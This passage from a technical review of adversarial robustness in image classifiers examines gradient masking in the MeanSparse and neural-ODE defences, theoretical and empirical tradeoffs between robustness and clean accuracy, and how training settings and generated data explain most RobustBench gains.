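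MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack on several leading networks and barely changed clean accuracy. But the operator's slope is zero near the mean, so it blocks gradients there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and tested for it on a small ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the operator raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is weak evidence because Square Attack is much less effective on that network than gradient attacks, which lower its accuracy to about 49% without the operator.

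They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changing values the operator would replace. It lowered the modified network's accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, two points above the unmodified network's 51.56%. But the attack's loss gradient still has to pass through the operator, so the attack probably misses changes that would push a value out of the blocked range.

A stronger attack replaces the operator's derivative with a more useful one when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding. RobustBench lists the results for three modified networks.

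| Network | Unmodified (AutoAttack) | With MeanSparse (AutoAttack) | With MeanSparse (stronger attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the stronger attack removed the whole gain and left the modified network below the AutoAttack figure for the original.

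### The neural-ODE add-on

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang and Ding, 2021) added a block near the end of the network to cancel small disturbances. The block uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE) to describe how the network's features change over simulated time. Training shapes the equation so that the features settle at stable points, and the features of a slightly altered image should settle at the same point as those of the original.

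For a single feature z, the equation dz/dt = −(z − 1) has a stable point at 1. If an attack moves the feature to 1.2, the disturbance of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.001 after five units of time. But the gradient also shrinks by a factor of about 150 as it passes back through the block, which makes the attack harder to compute. With a more complicated equation that has several stable points, a larger disturbance can still push the features towards a different one and change the label.

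This probably explains why, on RobustBench, the block raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.58% to 71.28%, but accuracy fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples that avoid the weak gradient because they were made on the original network.

### Comparing modified and unmodified networks

These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse and the ODE block improve robustness, but they do not prove that either makes a network less robust. Every figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the unmodified networks may not have been tested with equally strong attacks. The 73.71% for the unmodified WRN-94-16 comes from AutoAttack alone, and a further attack might lower it by more than the 0.61 points that now separate it from the MeanSparse version.

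The CIFAR-100 network faced one additional attack, MALT, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.01 points, to 42.66%. That makes a large hidden weakness less likely, but the gap to the MeanSparse version is only 0.41 points. A fairer test would also test the original network on the images that fooled each modified network, and count an error whenever either set of attacks succeeds.

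## What robustness costs, and which attacks it does not cover

After adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than after ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or comes from limited data and imperfect training. A network trained to resist one kind of change to an image may also still fail against another.

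### A cost built into the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each "image" with label y = +1 or −1 has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1) = ηy + noise with standard deviation 1

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the correct label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features is about 0.03 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

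An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, so that they look exactly like the other class's weak features. The sign of their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

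The first limit is that a classifier that errs on at most 1% of clean images can correctly label at most 19% of attacked ones. In 5% of clean images, the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones point to the correct class. To keep its total error within 1%, the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of this group. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an image whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like a member of this group from the other class. The classifier therefore mislabels at least four fifths of these attacked images, so at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, are correctly labeled. It also mislabels the remaining 5%, since all their features now point to the wrong class.

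A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. In this problem, robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, however much training data there is.

Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on the more informative pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

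### Training on non-robust features alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs contain such features too. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change. To build a training set in which only non-robust features were useful, they:

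1. took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class at random, such as "cat";
2. changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat;
3. labelled the result "cat", although it still looked like a dog.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. To a person, the training labels would have looked wrong. In a second version, a fixed rule set the target class, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

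| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second version is stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy. In the first, the perturbations might have added a little visible evidence for the target class, and a later analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found a small effect of this kind. In the second, the visible content consistently points to the wrong class, so a network that had learned it would label test photographs of dogs as cats.

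"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which unrelated images were altered until an adversarially trained network's internal features for them matched those of training images. A new network trained normally on the altered images had good clean accuracy and some robustness. When the images were made with an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, and a network that ignores non-robust features loses information that helps it classify clean images.

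Some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and calls these perturbations "adversarial bugs". The distinction affects how much clean accuracy a network must lose to become robust, because fixing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy.

### Are the classes too close together?

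If two images from different classes were less than 2ε apart, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label it correctly in both cases. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for four datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget ε |
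|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The measurements exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets. Every distance is more than 2ε. The values of ε for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are smaller than usual, but the distances would also exceed 2ε at the usual values of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for Restricted ImageNet.

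Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust to any change smaller than r. The classifier gives each image the label of the class with the closest member. A changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255. The proof does not cover the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because noise makes its two classes overlap.

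The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no practical way to train one, because it requires the distance to every possible image of a class. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that people misclassified after a change of 8/255, although each image was still far from any photograph of another class.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, since robust networks perform much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two methods based on the TRADES loss and raised both clean and robust accuracy.

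### How limited data lowers accuracy

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that the loss of accuracy should disappear with enough data, because people are both accurate and robust to changes they cannot see. It also explains how correctly labelled extra examples can make a classifier worse when data is scarce.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. With a single example, (0, 0, 1), whose target value is 1, training gives (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the second is correct. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose target value is also 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong by 0.5. If the second input varies much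 more than the first in new data, the error in the second weight outweighs the improvement in the first. With variances of 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

Adversarial training can do similar damage by forcing the network to fit the area around each training image, which makes it fit the overall pattern less well. Extra unlabelled images help the network recover that pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used, eliminates the drop in accuracy in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, it eliminated part of the drop.

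| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with the same photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra photographs also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between 96.4% and 91.8%. The cost fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

More training data can widen or narrow the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had very few images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when they had more. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They cite a theoretical study that could explain both results. It predicts that, for small perturbation budgets, the gap first widens and then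 closes as the dataset grows. If the budget is large enough to change the true label, some gap remains even with unlimited data.

### The cost in recent networks

The best CIFAR-10 networks now have clean accuracies of 93–95%. The clean accuracy of one of them, the ViT-B/2 that Huang and colleagues trained with diffusion features, is within 0.1 points of that of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, so the early networks were far from any limit the data might impose.

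That comparison does not show that robust training no longer lowers clean accuracy, because the ordinary network had an older design and was trained without generated images. An ordinary network trained with extra photographs had already reached 96.4%. The loss is clearly larger on CIFAR-100, since mixing the most robust network on RobustBench with an ordinary one can raise clean accuracy by about ten points, with some loss of robustness.

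In theory, a classifier can also achieve both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy under favourable conditions. In the simplified vision transformer Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2026, the bound on clean test error does not depend on the attacker's budget, provided the budget is small enough compared with the signal. Real photographs probably contain both strong signals and weak, easily reversed ones, so they may fall between this case and the one Tsipras and colleagues studied.

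### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the way a network stores features. A layer with 20 internal values can represent more than 20 features if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually causes little trouble because most features are absent from any given input.

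An attacker can exploit overlaps between feature directions by activating many features slightly. Suppose the direction of a target feature overlaps with those of 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Changing the target directly adds 0.1 to its activation, while changing the other 50 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at each layer.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had suggested a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability but was cautious about how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended its experiments by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the features were in the training data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in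 opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the features of ordinary networks interfered with each other about twice as much as those of robust ones.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. On ImageNet, the activations of a ResNet-18 were easier to reconstruct when the network had been trained against larger attacks. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated an average of 351 features, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM images.

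This evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that would make reconstruction easier, but the loss of variety that Huang and colleagues measured in adversarially trained features might do so, even if the features overlap just as much. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports the same link between superposition and robustness with toy models and public datasets.

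If superposition is a main cause, robustness will always reduce a network's effective capacity, because superposition lets a small network behave like a larger one. A larger network could recover some of the lost accuracy, but not in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, where the limit comes from the data.

### From one norm to another

Training a network on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not ensure robustness at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The training perturbations can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, but only when they change all 3,072 colour values, whereas an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 can stay within 8/255 per value only if it is spread over at least about 254 values. Concentrated on a single value, it is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Complete robustness at 8/255 would guarantee robustness only to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8/255, or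 about 0.03.

Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested them with AutoAttack under three norms to measure how far the robustness carried over. One of these was the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to an image's colour values. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, an attacker can change 75 of an image's 150,528 colour values by the full range.

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
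|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Some robustness carries over, but accuracy under ℓ1 attacks is low for every network. These accuracies also depend on the chosen budgets, so a lower number in one column does not necessarily mean that its norm is inherently harder to defend against.

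Accuracy under the training attack is a poor predictor of accuracy under other attacks. The two ConvNeXt networks differ by less than a percentage point under ℓ∞ attacks but by about ten points under the others. Heavy data augmentation raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of the ConvNeXt without a stem by about five points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1%, so a method can improve a network's place on an ℓ∞ leaderboard while making it less robust to other attacks.

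### Training against several kinds of change

The min-max objective works with any set of permitted changes, so a defender can include several norms and train on the most damaging change from any of them:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max over norms of ( max_(δ∈S_norm) L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

Training against a separate 10-step attack for each of three norms takes 31 forward and backward passes per update, compared with 11 for a single norm. Singh and colleagues note that it also gives less robustness to each norm than training for that norm alone. This training makes sense when the attacker's choice of norm is unknown, but the model will score lower on a leaderboard that tests only one norm.

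Many changes that leave a picture recognisable do not fit any of these budgets. A rotation moves edges across the image and can change individual colour values by far more than 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. An ordinary network with 94.6% clean accuracy labelled only 0.2% of images correctly under the worst combination. Training on the most damaging of ten random combinations for each image raised robust accuracy to 73.9% and clean accuracy to 95.0%. Training on random combinations, without looking for the worst, gave 67.7% robust accuracy.

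Robustness does not always reduce clean accuracy. Objects in ordinary photographs appear at slightly different angles and positions, so training on small rotations and shifts probably helps on clean images too.

Adversarial patches and fog also fall outside the usual perturbation budgets. A patch may replace every pixel in a small area, so it exceeds the ℓ∞ limit even if the rest of the image is unchanged. Fog that brightens a whole image by 20/255 exceeds the limit at every pixel, although a person can easily see through it. High accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to either.

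### Averages can hide weak classes

RobustBench gives one robust accuracy for each network, averaged over all test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an average of 70% could mean 70% in every class, or 90% in five classes and 50% in the other five. An attacker who can choose which objects to target would choose from the weaker five. Classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs, are likely to be weaker, because telling them apart depends more on fine detail that a small change can alter.

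## Why so many published defences are small changes to one method

Nearly all the networks at the top of RobustBench come from the same training procedure. In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, seven papers account for the top ten entries. Each paper either trains a network on attacked images, most of which are synthetic, or adds a component to a network that someone else trained that way.

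### Dozens of variants

Carlini and colleagues noticed this pattern while collecting defences for *AutoAdvExBench*. They started with 612,495 papers, almost all those posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. They sorted these by hand and kept 211 that certainly proposed one, had public code and differed enough from each other. After a few hours' work on each, they could run only 46. Most of the others failed because their code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

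They deliberately left out most versions of adversarial training. They wrote that dozens of these differ in details that matter for training but "make no difference from an evaluation perspective". An attack that defeats one version would very likely defeat the others, so they kept only one or a few. They published no count of the variants they dropped, so "dozens" is an informed estimate. Croce and colleagues had similarly observed that the best entries on their leaderboard were still PGD adversarial training or TRADES with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

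The table groups some well-known methods by the part of the procedure they change and gives the best known robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each.

| Method | Part changed | Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | (the basic method) | WRN-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| TRADES | Loss | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| Friendly adversarial training | Training attack | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.51% |
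| Adversarial weight perturbation | Weights during training | WRN-34-10 | None | 56.17% |
| LAS-AT | Training attack | WRN-34-10 | None | 56.26% |
| Low-temperature distillation | Labels | WRN-34-10 | None | 56.94% |
| Improved KL loss | Loss | WRN-34-10 | None | 57.09% |
| Growing training budget | Training attack | WRN-34-10 | None | 58.04% |
| TRADES with EDM images | Data | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
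| Improved KL loss with generated images | Loss and data | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.73% |
| MixedNUTS | Prediction step | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 69.71% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | Network and data | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

From TRADES onwards, the WRN-34-10 networks trained without extra images score within five points of each other, although their designers changed the attack, the loss, the labels or the weights. A network trained with the improved KL loss and 20 million generated images scored 10.6 points higher than one trained with the same loss but without those images, although it was slightly shallower. With the same network and number of images, replacing TRADES with the improved KL loss added only 0.4 points.

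### Why researchers keep returning to one procedure

The best-supported explanation is that most alternatives failed. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, so a researcher who wants a lasting result has good reason to start from adversarial training. The lower end of the leaderboard fits this explanation. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), which penalises sharp bends in the loss instead of training on attacked images, has 38.50% robust accuracy, and four other published defences have less than 2%.

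RobustBench's three entry rules also favour adversarial training, because they exclude many competing defences. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for robustness to several kinds of attack, applies the same rules, so neither leaderboard accepts purification methods. But the rules cannot be the original cause, because PGD training and TRADES had already produced winning entries in public competitions before RobustBench opened in 2020.

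The leaderboard probably also strengthens the pattern by making variants easier to produce. Researchers can load any of the more than 80 trained networks in its software library with two lines of code. They can then add a new prediction step to a leading network without doing the adversarial training themselves. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS both build on published networks in this way.

Researchers can also change one part of adversarial training at a time. They can replace the loss, for example, while keeping the same attack, images and network, and then combine the new loss with other people's improvements. But the gains do not necessarily add up. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) started with a WRN-34-10 at 52.19% robust accuracy. Separately, label smoothing of 0.2 raised this to 53.00% and Softplus, a smooth activation function, raised it to 52.70%.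 Together they gave 52.91%, slightly less than label smoothing alone.

Publishing habits may also contribute, though the evidence is circumstantial. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. But a single new variant can be enough for a paper. Friendly adversarial training appeared at a leading conference, and its network scores less than half a percentage point above TRADES under AutoAttack. The method was also designed for other purposes, including higher clean accuracy, so its publication does not prove that reviewers reward tiny gains in robustness, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

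### How far ordinary settings move the result

Small gains are easy to find when the method under comparison has poor settings. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batches held between 32 and 256 images, and the highest learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In its simplest form, the update is

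θ ← θ − η · (∇L + λθ)

where η is the learning rate, ∇L the gradient of the loss and λ the weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with different values of λ and kept the other settings fixed.

| Weight decay λ | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
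| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points of robust accuracy to PGD training. That is more than the gap on RobustBench between TRADES and the best WRN-34-10 trained without extra images. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the larger value.

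Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first but also began to overfit sooner. To test whether the earlier overfitting explained the whole difference, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate early, at epoch 40, before these networks overfitted. The networks then matched the clean accuracy of the network with more weight decay but were still less robust.

These results also show how unequal settings distort a comparison. TRADES leads PGD training by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. If TRADES used 0.0005 and PGD training used 0.0002, the lead would appear to be 5.1 points. With the values swapped, TRADES would appear to be more than a point behind. Rice and colleagues made a comparison similar to the swapped one when they found that early-stopped PGD training with 0.0005 matched the published result for TRADES, whose code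 used 0.0002.

Other settings had large effects too. On a ResNet-18, switching from the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered robust accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. On the WRN-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate in the same proportion recovered most of the lost accuracy. Starting with a low learning rate or a small attack and increasing it gradually made almost no difference.

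Pang and colleagues also tested stopping the training attack early, the idea behind friendly adversarial training, under their common settings. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to about 86% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to about 46%. Friendly adversarial training's small lead over TRADES on RobustBench may therefore come from something other than the weaker attack.

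Pang and colleagues' own leaderboard entry, which reached 54.39%, is a WRN-34-20 retrained with TRADES and better settings, with no new method. They reported that their retrained TRADES networks beat the best earlier ones in the AutoAttack benchmark they used for comparison, but they caution that the best settings may differ on other datasets. The problem also occurs outside PGD training. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares methods of certified training, which makes it easier to prove that a network is robust. With fair schedules and well-chosen settings, almost all the algorithms did better than their published results, and the claimed advantage of the recent ones shrank significantly.

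### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) describe a "crisis of comparability" in research on fast adversarial training. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one program and trained each with the same network, the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra images. They repeated every run with three random seeds and used held-out images to choose which epoch's model to keep.

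Six one-step methods compared under equal conditions reached between 49.44% and 50.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, even though they start the attack from different perturbations or add different terms to the loss. Weight averaging had a much larger effect, raising the accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%.

Whether one-step training matches PGD training thus depends on the baseline. All six one-step methods beat PGD training without averaging by more than five points but fall slightly short of PGD training with averaging. The baseline without averaging also looks weak, since Pang and colleagues had reached 48.51% without averaging on the same type of network, with the same batch size and weight decay but a different learning-rate schedule. Four of the six one-step methods come from Pan and Yao's group, which is another reason to want an independent repetition.

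The repeated runs showed differences that a single run could have hidden. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages a nearly linear loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one collapse to about 3% would produce those figures, in which case a single run would probably have given about 47%. Rankings also changed between datasets. Of the six methods, NuAT was the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it averaged 14.41%, more than 12 points behind LIET, another of the six.

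Common settings are not automatically fair, because they may happen to suit one method better than another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes the other approach and tunes the settings separately for each combination of network and loss. This allows every method to do its best, but it needs much more computation, and it is fair only if each method receives the same amount of tuning. With either approach, a comparison between two training methods should keep the following the same:

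- **The network**, including its size and any earlier training.
- **The training images themselves**, since an equal number is not enough. For *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, researchers sorted 6 million generated images by how realistic a trained discriminator judged them and split them into ten equal groups. ResNet-18 networks trained on different groups differed by up to four points in robust accuracy.
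- **The ordinary settings**, such as weight decay, batch size, training length and weight averaging, or else the effort spent on tuning them.
- **The choice of the final epoch**, which should use held-out images and not the test set.
- **The test attack and the exact budget.** Several RobustBench entries, including TRADES, use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314.

Each method also needs several runs, because results vary by chance. Gowal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.23 points for PGD training. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.23 × √2, or about 0.33 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of 0.6. If other methods vary about as much, chance could also explain the 0.09 points between LAS-AT and weight perturbation on the leaderboard, and the 0.43 points between friendly adversarial training and TRADES.

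### What the changes achieved together

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack, rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 73.71% for the present record. No single invention accounts for this large improvement. The table shows one sequence of published results between the two.

| Stage | Network | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
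|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD training | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% | |
| PGD training with better settings | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 8.2 points |
| TRADES with the same weight decay | WRN-34-10 | 53.83% | 1.6 points |
| Best listed method without extra images | WRN-34-10 | 58.04% | 4.2 points |
| 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 9.3 points |
| More images, a larger network and more computation | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 6.4 points |

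About 24 of the 30 points come from settings, images and computation. Changes to the loss and the training attack, which so many papers study, account for most of the other six. This split is approximate because several things change between some of the rows, and a different order would give different gains.

This progress does not contradict the remark by Carlini and colleagues that the variants make no difference to an evaluation. They were choosing targets for attack programs, and the same program can attack a network trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0005 without the attacker knowing which value the designer chose. But the attack fails on about six more images in every hundred at 0.0005, so a detail that does not matter when designing an attack can have a large effect on how often it succeeds.

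Changing the loss can also matter under careful comparison. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares two losses, PGD training and TRADES, using the same training attack for both. It tests them on 40 pretrained networks, with three ways of adapting the networks to new data and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations. TRADES did better overall, and significantly better on the large networks. The tests included clean images, attacks under three norms and common faults such as blur and noise, so the result does not depend on a single leaderboard score. The study used pretrained networks and small training sets, so the advantage may differ for networks trained from random weights.

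Some variants are useful without any gain in accuracy. In Pan and Yao's tests, LIET trained a CIFAR-10 network in about 43 minutes, while PGD training with weight averaging took 117 minutes and produced a network only half a point more robust. Someone with a small budget could sensibly prefer the faster method, but an accuracy ranking would not show the difference in training time.

### Telling a new defence from a variant

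One way to tell a variant of adversarial training from a different defence is to check whether the attacker has to do anything new. TRADES, weight perturbation and training on generated images all produce an ordinary network, which AutoAttack can test without modification, so they count as variants. Diffusion purification counts as a different defence because it adds steps to how the classifier reaches its answer, and the attacker has to account for them.

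A defence that adds a new component may be harder to attack only because the component hides the gradient, as k-Winners-Take-All did. Ordinary PGD can also overestimate the robustness of a defence that changes only the training. It does so by almost 20 points for GAIRAT, which changes only the weight of each image in the training loss. A variant therefore still needs testing with several attacks, even when its finished network has no unusual components.

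A more informative test is to remove adversarial training and measure how much robustness remains. Almost none remains with MeanSparse, a TRADES penalty on random changes, or extra photographs, so all three depend on adversarial training. Randomised smoothing is a separate defence. Adversarial training improves it, but training on noisy images alone is enough to certify many test images.

Designers who combine a new component with adversarial training should report results under equally strong attacks for the component alone, adversarial training alone, and the two together. Testing adversarial training alone is essential because the added component can make it less effective, as thermometer encoding did.
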